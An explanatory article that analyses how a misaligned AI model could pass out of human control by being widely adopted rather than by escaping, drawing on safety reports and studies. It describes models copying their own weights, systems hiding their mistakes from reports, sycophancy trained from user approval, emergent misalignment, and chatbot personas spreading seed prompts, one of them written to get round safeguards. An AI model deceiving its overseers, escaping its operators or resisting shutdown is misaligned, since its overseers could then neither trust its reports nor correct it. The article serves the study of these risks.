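# Loss of control over AI through legitimate demand rather than escape

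## Two ways an AI system can pass out of human control

In writing on AI risk, loss of control means that an AI system does things people do not want and nobody can correct or stop it any longer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Most discussion imagines a system that works against its overseers, for instance by copying itself to machines they cannot reach or by making itself hard to switch off. A second route, which has been studied much less, is that a faulty system can spread because people like it. They download it, adapt it, build products on it and arrange their work around it. By the time someone finds the fault, stopping the system would require the agreement of many people who each have a reason to refuse.

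### One model, two paths

Suppose a company trains a language model to do office work. Reviewers score the model's output during training, and since they cannot check everything, a report that sounds finished tends to score better than one that admits to a problem. The resulting model does good work but leaves its own mistakes out of its reports, which nobody intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 contributing experts, describes a real case of this mechanism, an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at getting the answers right.

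The office model is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues or favours outcomes its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system need not be malicious, conscious or even clever. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

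What a model has learned in training is stored in its *weights*, the numbers (often many billions) that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Who can stop a model therefore depends largely on who has its weights, which differs between the two paths.

On the first path, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and gives the model a browser, a code editor and a company account. The model then copies its weights to outside servers and starts a second copy there. This is an *escape*, a system copying itself, or acting, beyond the computers and permissions its operators gave it. To escape this way, the model would have to access its own weights, rent computers, pass cloud companies' identity checks, and keep paying the bill without anyone noticing. Researchers have seen parts of this. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues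 cite, a model copied what the researchers presented as its own weights to new servers when it had the chance. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably complete other steps, including passing identity checks. But the replication tests they show used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which later models have long surpassed.

On the second path, the company publishes the weights. A software firm downloads them, trains the model further on medical notes and sells the result to clinics. A hobbyist compresses the model to fit on a laptop. A city council uses a copy to process permits. A rival firm trains a smaller model on the original's outputs. People, rather than the model itself, make every copy. Two years later, the company finds out what the model leaves out of its reports. It takes down the download page and asks everybody to stop using the model. But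 the software firm has clinics under contract, the hobbyist never saw the notice, and the council has laid off the staff who used to process permits.

The published model is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its weights and run them without the developer's continuing consent. With a *closed* model, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders use the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. Some developers also let customers adapt a closed model through the API. "Open source" is a stronger term than "open-weight" and usually implies that the training code and data are public as well.

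The software firm used *fine-tuning* for its clinics, which means further training an existing model on new data to change its behaviour. Its product and the hobbyist's compressed version are both *derivatives*, because they come from the original weights. The rival firm used *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. It copied no weights, so its model is not a derivative, though it may still resemble the model that produced the outputs. The record of which model came from which is called *lineage*. Bengio and colleagues describe research into inferring lineage from the models themselves, which suggests that people don't keep such records reliably.

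An *operator* is whoever runs a copy of a model and can stop that copy. The developer of a closed model can usually repair it or shut it down for every user at once. The published model has as many operators as there are people running it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which hinders casual malicious users, but copies on other machines remain and the developer cannot make anyone install a repair. A *withdrawal* is an attempt by a developer or an authority to end the use of a model already in use. It is difficult after the escape because the former operator cannot reach a running copy, and after the publication because no one can stop every copy, even though each has an operator who could stop it.

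### Active and passive loss of control

Whether the second path counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same assessment, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt it. It defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also uses. The escaped model fits this definition well. The published model fits less well, because there is a clear path to regaining control, which is for every operator to stop running it, and the obstacle is how much would be lost by stopping. The 2026 edition can include this case because its main text requires only that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", though its glossary keeps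 the older wording.

The phrase "anyone's control" causes a further difficulty because each clinic controls its own copy but nobody controls the whole population of copies, and these definitions do not distinguish the two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is more helpful here because it starts from the human side. It argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that control is a matter of degree and exists at several scales, from the individual upward. On that view, a clinic can keep control of its copy while a country's health service has lost control of the model.

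Both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* divide loss of control into an active and a passive form. In the active form, the system's own behaviour undermines control, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions that are then made too fast, or are too complex or opaque, for anyone to supervise. Or people trust the system so much that they stop supervising it. The 2025 edition connects the passive form with competition, which can push a company or government to delegate more than it would like, and with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Even so, their chapter on loss of control sets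 the passive form aside in a footnote, and the 2025 edition says it has been studied particularly little.

Escape is active. *Spread by demand*, meaning growth in a system's copies or use because people choose to copy, adapt or deploy it, is closer to the passive form but differs from it. Passive loss can happen with a single well-aligned system that never leaves its developer's servers, if people stop supervising it. A misaligned model can also spread through a thousand firms that all monitor it and find it useful. The office model blurs this distinction slightly, because leaving mistakes out of a report weakens oversight, but the habit comes from how reviewers scored it and not from a plan to stay in use. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis from systems engineering, describes the passive form more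 loosely, as people ceasing to exercise meaningful oversight "for a variety of reasons", which could include liking the product. Neither account of the passive form involves copying, which is much of the reason spread by demand is hard to undo. Gradual disempowerment, the idea that people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, is even less like spread by demand, since it needs no misaligned system.

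According to Bengio and colleagues, the active form of loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. They break the environment down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. In an escape, capabilities matter most, because the system has to gain access that people did not mean to give it. When a system spreads through demand, the environment matters most. Customers give the system access to payment accounts or patient records because the product is useless without it, and they also do the work of copying the system. A model could therefore move far out of human control through demand even if it lacked the capabilities to escape.

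### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked at what events people mean when they write about loss of control. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four existing definitions, and judged only 12 of those concrete enough to estimate their financial cost. They ranked the 12 by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. In their account, interrupting the harm means both keeping the system from taking further unintended actions and halting any process it has already started.

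Three degrees come out of this. *Deviation* is harm that is small and easy to contain. Among their examples are a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is total and permanent, human extinction being the main case. The line between deviation and bounded loss runs at about 1.4 billion dollars of economic damage. That figure comes from a US government risk assessment of 2011, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from one billion dollars upward, and Stix and colleagues adjusted it for inflation. Their scale is logarithmic:

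score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On this scale, $1.4 billion scores 62, and the most expensive scenarios, at $550 trillion, score 100. Eight of the twelve scenarios count as bounded and four as strict. None falls below the threshold, and the least expensive costs $30 billion.

A single misleading report from the office model would be a deviation, but many such reports together might not be. If the omissions cost each user 100 dollars a year, five million users would lose 1.5 billion dollars in three years, which is above the limit for a deviation. The taxonomy classifies events, and it fits this case poorly because the losses would build up gradually. Stix and colleagues recognize the general problem, calling loss of control potentially a "creeping problem" in which the moment of losing control is hard to identify, especially in advance. They also leave human disempowerment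 out of their scheme as too uncertain.

Persistence is the more problematic measure. For lack of better data, Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for persistence as for severity, so all twelve scenarios lie on one diagonal, from mild and easily stopped to terrible and unstoppable. They note that the two measures need not always match but consider them near enough for the cases they plotted, which seems fair for pandemics and wars. A published model with a modest fault falls off this diagonal because it does limited harm but nobody can recall it. It is too hard to contain to count as a deviation and, at least at first, does too little economic damage to count as a bounded loss. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* offers a good comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

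Spread by demand may fit better under another concept in the same work, the "state of vulnerability". In this state, AI systems already have, or could obtain, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control once something triggers it, whether misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push societies towards this state, as people give AI systems higher-stakes work and wider permissions. Wide adoption of a misaligned model would be one way to reach it, and the misalignment that could trigger loss of control would already be present.

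### What the scenario needs and what it can do without

Loss of control through legitimate demand has three essential features: the system is misaligned, it spreads because people choose to spread it, and the spread is hard to reverse. Each feature excludes a similar case that lacks it.

An AI system that people depend on but that is not misaligned is a popular product. An office may be unable to function without its spreadsheet program, and may have a bad contract for it, but nobody needs to withdraw the program because of the outcomes it tends to produce. The boundary between unreliability and misalignment is not sharp. A model that gets random sums wrong is unreliable, while one whose errors all tend to make its own work look good is misaligned, and it can take many outputs to tell them apart.

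In misuse, the harmful aim is the user's, whereas spread by demand doesn't require anyone to intend harm. If a criminal strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it for fraud, the model does just what the criminal intends. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment broadly enough to include conflict with the intentions of society as a whole, so the criminal's model might still count as misaligned. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* is more useful here because its main discussion treats a misaligned system as one that conflicts with the intentions of both its developers and its users.

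The requirement of voluntary spread excludes escape. It also excludes the theft or leak of model weights, but not voluntary adoption that follows. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and they expect stolen weights to pose much the same risks as published ones. A thief who keeps the weights private creates no demand. If the weights appear on a public site and thousands of people begin to build on them, demand drives the spread from then on, even though the developer never agreed to the first copy.

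Reversal is easy when people use a closed model casually, because a developer who finds a fault can replace the model overnight. It becomes hard when there are too many independent operators, as is usual with open weights, or when users depend on the system so heavily that they would lose work, safety, money or a relationship they value if it stopped. Such dependence can develop with a closed model too. Some AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional company, have tens of millions of users, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company running such a service from its own servers could switch it off in a minute, but might have good reason to be afraid to. The scenario therefore does not require open weights, though they make it much easier to reach.

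The system doesn't need to intend any of this either. The office model spreads because it does useful work, not because it has a goal of being in many places. In a worse version, a system could behave well so that people will adopt it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls the general pattern deceptive alignment, meaning misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at least initially appears benign. Such a system would be harder to catch before it spread, but people who had come to rely on it would face the same difficulties in stopping as those who relied on the office model.

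### A review of the evidence that leaves this case out

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), the most careful grading of the evidence on loss of control, does not cover this scenario. It examined 19 studies of eight properties treated as necessary for loss of control in threat models: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (the coin example), persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

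Their overall verdict is "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious limits. This is not an estimate of probability, and it is based on systems available up to mid-2025. They gave six of the eight properties the same rating. They rated situational awareness weakly implausible. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it had conflicting results.

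Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view and consider only active loss of control that no human intended and that involves power-seeking systems, which gather resources and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. They exclude passive loss of control, as well as delegated control, in which a system acts on its estimate of what people approve of without waiting for instructions. Their verdict is therefore not evidence for or against spread by demand.

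The review's studies of reward hacking and deception still matter for both paths, because they are evidence about whether models come out of training misaligned. Its rating for autonomous replication matters mainly for the first path, escape. If no model could copy itself to outside servers and keep running there, escape would fail, but the clinics and the council would still be using the copies they chose to install.

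## What counts as legitimate demand, and when a system creates its own

*Legitimate demand* means lawful, uncoerced adoption by people entitled to make that choice. The clinics and the city council that installed the office model met all three conditions. In many countries, demand from a firm that knowingly builds on stolen weights is not lawful. A supplier is coerced if it installs a model because a ministry threatens to cancel its contract, but not if it does so because its competitors have become cheaper. An employee who connects a chatbot to patient records without the clinic's knowledge isn't entitled to make that choice, even if the result is useful.

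The definition deliberately covers only how a decision came about, not whether the adopters knew what they were getting or whether the decision was fair to anyone else. The clinics, for example, did not know that the model's reports omit its own mistakes, and nobody consulted their patients.

### Four kinds of demand

With *informed demand*, the adopter knows about the system's flaw and wants the system anyway. Suppose a translation agency learns from a published test that a model glosses over passages it can't translate. The agency decides that this hardly matters for restaurant menus, so it uses the model for those but not for contracts.

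The clinics are a case of *demand despite a concealed flaw*. They want the model for something it really does, and they can't see the fault, though nobody need have hidden it. Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT from 2024. Its admirers complained that later models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this complaint by running 14 scripted conversations about emotional distress and companionship five times on each of three OpenAI models. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for the newer GPT-5-mini, too close to tell apart. But GPT-4o was worse at noticing that a user was in danger (8.41 against 9.20). Early in a conversation with a self-harming minor, it scored 3.6, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

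GPT-4o was also more careful about giving advice, so it wasn't worse in every way. The version Keeman and Keeman accessed through the API may also not be the one ChatGPT users had grown fond of. Still, a user who loved the model's warmth could not see the warnings it missed in other people's conversations.

*Induced demand* is demand produced by the system's own behaviour, such as flattery, rather than by benefit to the user. Flattery in chatbots is usually called *sycophancy*, a term that covers any excessive agreement with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to side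 with them or not to. Those who got the flattering version ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported a 9% rise in perceived quality.

The researchers varied only the flattery, so the flattery explains the participants' greater wish to return. It is harder to say whether it also did them any good. Feeling supported has some value, and the experiments measured what people intended after a single conversation but didn't follow up with them later. But in the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where most outside readers had thought them in the wrong, and the flattering answers still made them surer that they were right.

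The remaining kind is *competitive pressure*, where each firm adopts AI because its rivals do. A freight broker who distrusts a model may install it anyway, because rivals who use it quote prices in seconds and customers won't wait. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a hypothetical scenario in which firms check their AI systems' work carefully at first, stop after months without a correction, and then hand over bank accounts and hiring, because firms that hold back lose to those that don't. The scenario doesn't require anyone to be flattered or deceived.

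A single adoption can be of several kinds at once, because what adopters know about a system is separate from why they want it. A person can know that a chatbot flatters them and still return for the flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The company published two explanations. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback and reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave the details.

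OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each matters a good deal. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

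Before launch, the automated tests generally came out well. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the experts' unease and launched the model.

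The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since called the launch "the wrong call".

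OpenAI used user approval both to train the model and to test it. A model trained towards thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whatever people's reasons for clicking, so the A/B test had little chance of catching the fault. The expert testers could catch it because their judgement didn't depend on those clicks. User feedback was still useful, since a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong, and it was among the signals OpenAI watched over that weekend. Exactly how much the thumbs signal contributed to the fault is unclear, because several changes went in together and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

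Data from another company's chatbot suggest that the problem is general. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which stands in for human judges during training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

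OpenAI's proposed remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with the people in the Claude data who sent messages the chatbot had written for them and regretted it at once ("it wasn't me"). It would do less for users who came to believe in a conspiracy after the chatbot confirmed it. Some ended relationships or lost money, and most still believed it when the conversation ended. Users' approval is decent evidence of alignment when they can check the result, for instance by running the code a model wrote, but poor evidence when the model's fault affects their judgement.

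### Chatbot personas and the people who repost them

Flattery brings the same user back, but a chatbot's behaviour might also lead users to spread it to others. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes what looks like a case of this. In the pattern Lopez found on Reddit, a user announces that their AI has "awakened", and over the following weeks the chatbot writes more and more of the user's posts, which dwell on spirals, recursion and consciousness. Many users then circulate texts for recreating such a chatbot's *persona*, the character it keeps up in conversation, often with a name. "Seeds" are prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores" are files that describe one particular persona so it can reappear in a new chat or on another company's model.

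Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a later summary, reports that the persona began to direct a project in about 30% of cases, and quotes a Reddit user joking that "we are being used as copy and paste bots". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations, revising it between them. The chatbot replied that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

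It seems safe to conclude that these texts exist, that people copy them and that some work. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the right sort. The rest of the survey is less solid because it covers people who chose to post in public, Lopez had few transcripts of how their personas began, and the estimate of the total is a guess. The sycophantic update can't have started the trend, since the surge began in early April, some weeks before it. Lopez suspects an earlier update, on 27 March.

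The stronger claim is that the personas are replicators, which spread and evolve somewhat like genes or viruses. If so, a new persona would have to inherit its features from the text that produced it, and the variants that got people to repost them would have to become more common. One commenter on the post doubted that personas inherit their features, suggesting that each model may already tend to play this character, so that the seed text only triggers it and carries little information. Lopez conceded in the discussion that the chatbots might mostly be producing the personas independently.

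An experiment with AI agents gives some support to both sides. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them instructions to hold and spread a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. An AI system had rewritten these instructions over many generations, based on how well each version spread. A belief counted as having spread to an agent if the agent had clearly advocated it in its own memory file by the end. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped almost all of the spread.

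Whatever the belief, the messages shared a style, with talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance, much like the Reddit posts. This is consistent with a tendency already present in the models. The experiment bred messages to spread and involved no human users, so it shows that such copying can happen, but not that it explains what happened on Reddit.

Another possible route is through training data. Lopez found that many of the personas' manifestos were explicitly meant to reach the next generation of models. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) uses a design that can test whether a character survives this way. Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its original instructions leaked. Twelve models wrote a total of 4,536 fairy tales, with no instructions, with the leaked instructions, or with only the words "You are Sydney". If the name alone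 brings the character back, the models must have learned it from what people wrote about it.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later reply to Lopez, argues that if anything here replicates, it is the underlying pattern of text, and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it harmed its users as it spread. The reply predicts distinct strains by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to posting on Reddit. It says that if everything still looked much the same by then, that would be evidence against strong selection. It is now late 2026, so repeating Lopez's survey would be a fair test.

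The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the word "parasitic" because the users may simply believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble, which would make this misguided altruism. Lopez answered that the users' consent and good motives have no bearing on whether a persona behaves like a parasite. Both could be right, since nostalgebraist is talking about why people repost and Lopez about what the reposting does. Much of this disagreement can stay open here, because whether the demand is induced depends on where the users' belief came from. If the chatbot persuaded the user that it was suffering, its behaviour produced the demand. The case for induced demand is weaker if the user already believed in sentient AI and went looking for a seed, and Lopez notes that users often do want to bring out this behaviour.

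### Three hard cases

Some people know about a flaw and want the system anyway. GPT-4o's sycophancy had been public knowledge for months when users began campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 of their posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with it and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. An AI model sorted the posts, and the figures don't describe GPT-4o's users in general because people who post under a campaign's hashtag are its most committed supporters. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users in online discussions of ChatGPT disagreed about its sycophancy. Some disliked it and stopped trusting the chatbot's opinions, while others valued the validation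 and credited it with helping their mental health.

Demand from such users is informed, but only about the flaw they know. Someone who knowingly accepted GPT-4o's flattery may not have known that it was also slower to detect a crisis. Their demand can also be induced, if the flattery keeps them using the model. None of this makes the demand illegitimate, and a developer who overrode it would need a better reason than that these users should have wanted something else.

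Suppose the head of procurement at a hospital chain buys the office model for 8,000 staff. The purchase is legitimate demand, because choosing the staff's software is part of the job. But one person made the decision, and a report of 8,000 new users makes it look as if 8,000 people judged the model and chose it. Some of the nurses may notice the missing mistakes within a week and still have to use it. The purchaser also has authority only over the tools that staff use and not, for example, over whether patients give up their right to an accurate record. However, one person's decision can be easier to reverse than one that 8,000 people made separately, at least before the hospitals have reorganised their work around the model.

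A system can also argue truthfully for its own adoption. Suppose a manager asks the office model whether to buy it, and it accurately lists its strengths and recommends itself. If the manager buys it for those strengths, the demand comes from benefit to the user and isn't induced, even though the model's recommendation led to the sale. But this model habitually leaves out its mistakes, and it can do that while saying only true things. Truthfulness is therefore too weak a test, and a better one is whether the manager would still buy the model after seeing its full record.

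The closest real cases are the personas that campaign for AI rights. Lopez was more comfortable with these than with any of the others, finding them mostly honest and in line with values their users already held. Hendrycks is warier and warns that systems that appeal to human compassion could lead governments to grant them a right not to be switched off. An honest argument deserves a hearing whoever makes it, but one model can make the same argument to millions of people in a week, and its developer would be wise to check whether training rewarded it for being right or for being persuasive.

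### If people chose it, who has lost control?

A sceptic could reply that people don't lose control when they knowingly choose something. Control is the ability to decide, and somebody who picks a flattering chatbot, or hands a tedious job to a model with known faults, has used that ability. On this view, people who call it a loss of control dislike the decision and so deny that it was one. Sharma and colleagues partly support the sceptic. They point out that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, since adults sometimes give up authority willingly, and that a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing any power. They also found that users approved of the more disempowering conversations, and allowed that this might reflect a "robust human desire to defer".

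One answer is that the people who choose a system are often not the people it harms. In the experiments on flattery, the person waiting for an apology had no say in which chatbot the other one consulted. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering version was also less likely to mention that person or their point of view. The clinics' patients are in the same position. But harm to bystanders doesn't always mean that anyone has lost control, since a factory that pollutes a river can be entirely under its owner's control. The harm does show that the adopters can't consent on everyone's behalf. It becomes a control problem when nobody who could speak for the people harmed is able to stop it.

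Adopters can also lose the ability to stop using a model over time. A clinic that could drop the model in its first month may find after three years that the staff who knew the old procedures have left. It agreed to use the model, but nobody asked whether it also agreed to be unable to stop. However, people knowingly make choices they can't undo, such as having an operation or selling a house, and nobody says they have lost control of their lives. Being stuck with a model therefore counts as a loss of control only if the adopters didn't foresee it, or if a flaw in the model came to light after they were already stuck.

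Competitive pressure is the hardest case for the sceptic, because everyone can be fully informed and still end up with a result nobody wanted. Suppose ten freight brokers use the same model, and each could save $1 million a year by no longer checking its work. Each broker that stops checking lets more errors through, which cost all ten brokers $200,000 each a year in disputes and insurance premiums. A broker who stops is $800,000 better off whatever the others do, so all ten stop. Each then saves $1 million but loses $2 million, which leaves it $1 million a year worse off than if they had all kept checking. Every broker still controls its own copy of the model, but as a group they have lost the ability to bring about the outcome each would prefer. A binding agreement or a regulation could restore that ability.

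The objection still holds in many cases. An adult who knows that a chatbot flatters, enjoys its company, neglects nobody and could give it up next week has not lost control of anything. The same is true of a town that knows a model's faults, openly debates how hard it would be to stop using it, and then votes to process its permits with it. Residents may come to regret the vote, but they keep control as long as they can hold another one and act on the result.

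## How a flaw is inherited and selected as people copy and adapt models

Once the office model is public, people will make different versions of it, some of which will leave out more mistakes than others. People will also copy some versions far more often than others. Whether the flaw becomes more common depends on which versions people copy and whether the flaw survives the copying. Natural selection is the standard theory for such questions, and Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it applies to AI.

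### The natural-selection argument

The argument starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out. *Variation* means that individuals differ in their traits. *Retention*, which biologists usually call inheritance, means that individuals resemble the earlier ones they came from. *Differential fitness* means that some variants propagate faster than others. The conditions don't require genes or bodies, so they can apply to ideas, web browsers or AI models. Retention doesn't require copying. According to Hendrycks, a model trained from scratch still inherits something if its developers reuse an older architecture or dataset.

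Hendrycks justifies the conditions with the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

change in average = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] ÷ w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is how many copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much the trait changes from the individual to its copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection because it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term, E(w × Δz), measures the average effect of copying on the trait, weighted by the number of copies. If fine-tuning tends to reduce a flaw, this term is negative, and the flaw becomes more common only if selection outweighs it.

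Hendrycks concludes from two further premises that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. One is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape the systems. The other is that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that propagates a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. A system can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful. Hendrycks also argues that an AI so tightly integrated into daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance is more likely to still be running in a few years than one that is simple to switch off.

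Spread by demand requires only that an existing flaw stays common, or becomes more common, while people copy and adapt the model for their own reasons. No model has to become selfish or power-seeking.

### Variation: what fine-tuning does to behaviour

Versions of the same model differ in how well aligned they are. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 92 of Google's Gemma3-12B with the original open-weight models. Some misalignment scores rose and others fell, by amounts that depended on the model and the kind of harm. On copyright, the fine-tuned versions of both models were safer on average than the originals.

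A narrow change in training can also have broad effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model score the answers for harm. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The fine-tuned version gave them about 20% of the time, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 about 50%. One answer advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this spread of misalignment beyond the training task *emergent misalignment*.

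In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. An assistant that secretly adds security holes to a user's program is behaving badly, and the model seems to learn to behave badly in general. The effect also appeared in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so that stage of training can't be the whole cause.

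The software firm that fine-tunes the office model on medical notes isn't trying to sabotage anyone, but other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice. However, in a follow-up study that Betley and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, so a few errors in the notes would probably not be enough to cause it.

A firm could check every training example, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a worse model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in their original setting, then tested them in settings where the same behaviour was inappropriate. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1% on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. The test questions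 corresponded to the training data, so these rates probably overstate what an ordinary user would see.

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in very large ones. In most cases the models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of task performance. Based on results from a smaller Qwen model, Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be such a simple fix. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that measured rates depend on the questions asked, the AI model judging the answers and the thresholds used.

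Applying the 20% figure to derivatives in general would therefore be a mistake. Whatever the rate, though, variation requires only that derivatives differ, and they clearly do.

### Inheritance through the weights

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study of resemblance between related models, compares their descriptions rather than their behaviour. It examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and treated each model's listing, such as its licence, languages and task, as a kind of DNA. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. This would be odd in a species that reproduces asexually, but it happens here because people change models quickly and in similar directions, for example towards English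 and shorter documentation.

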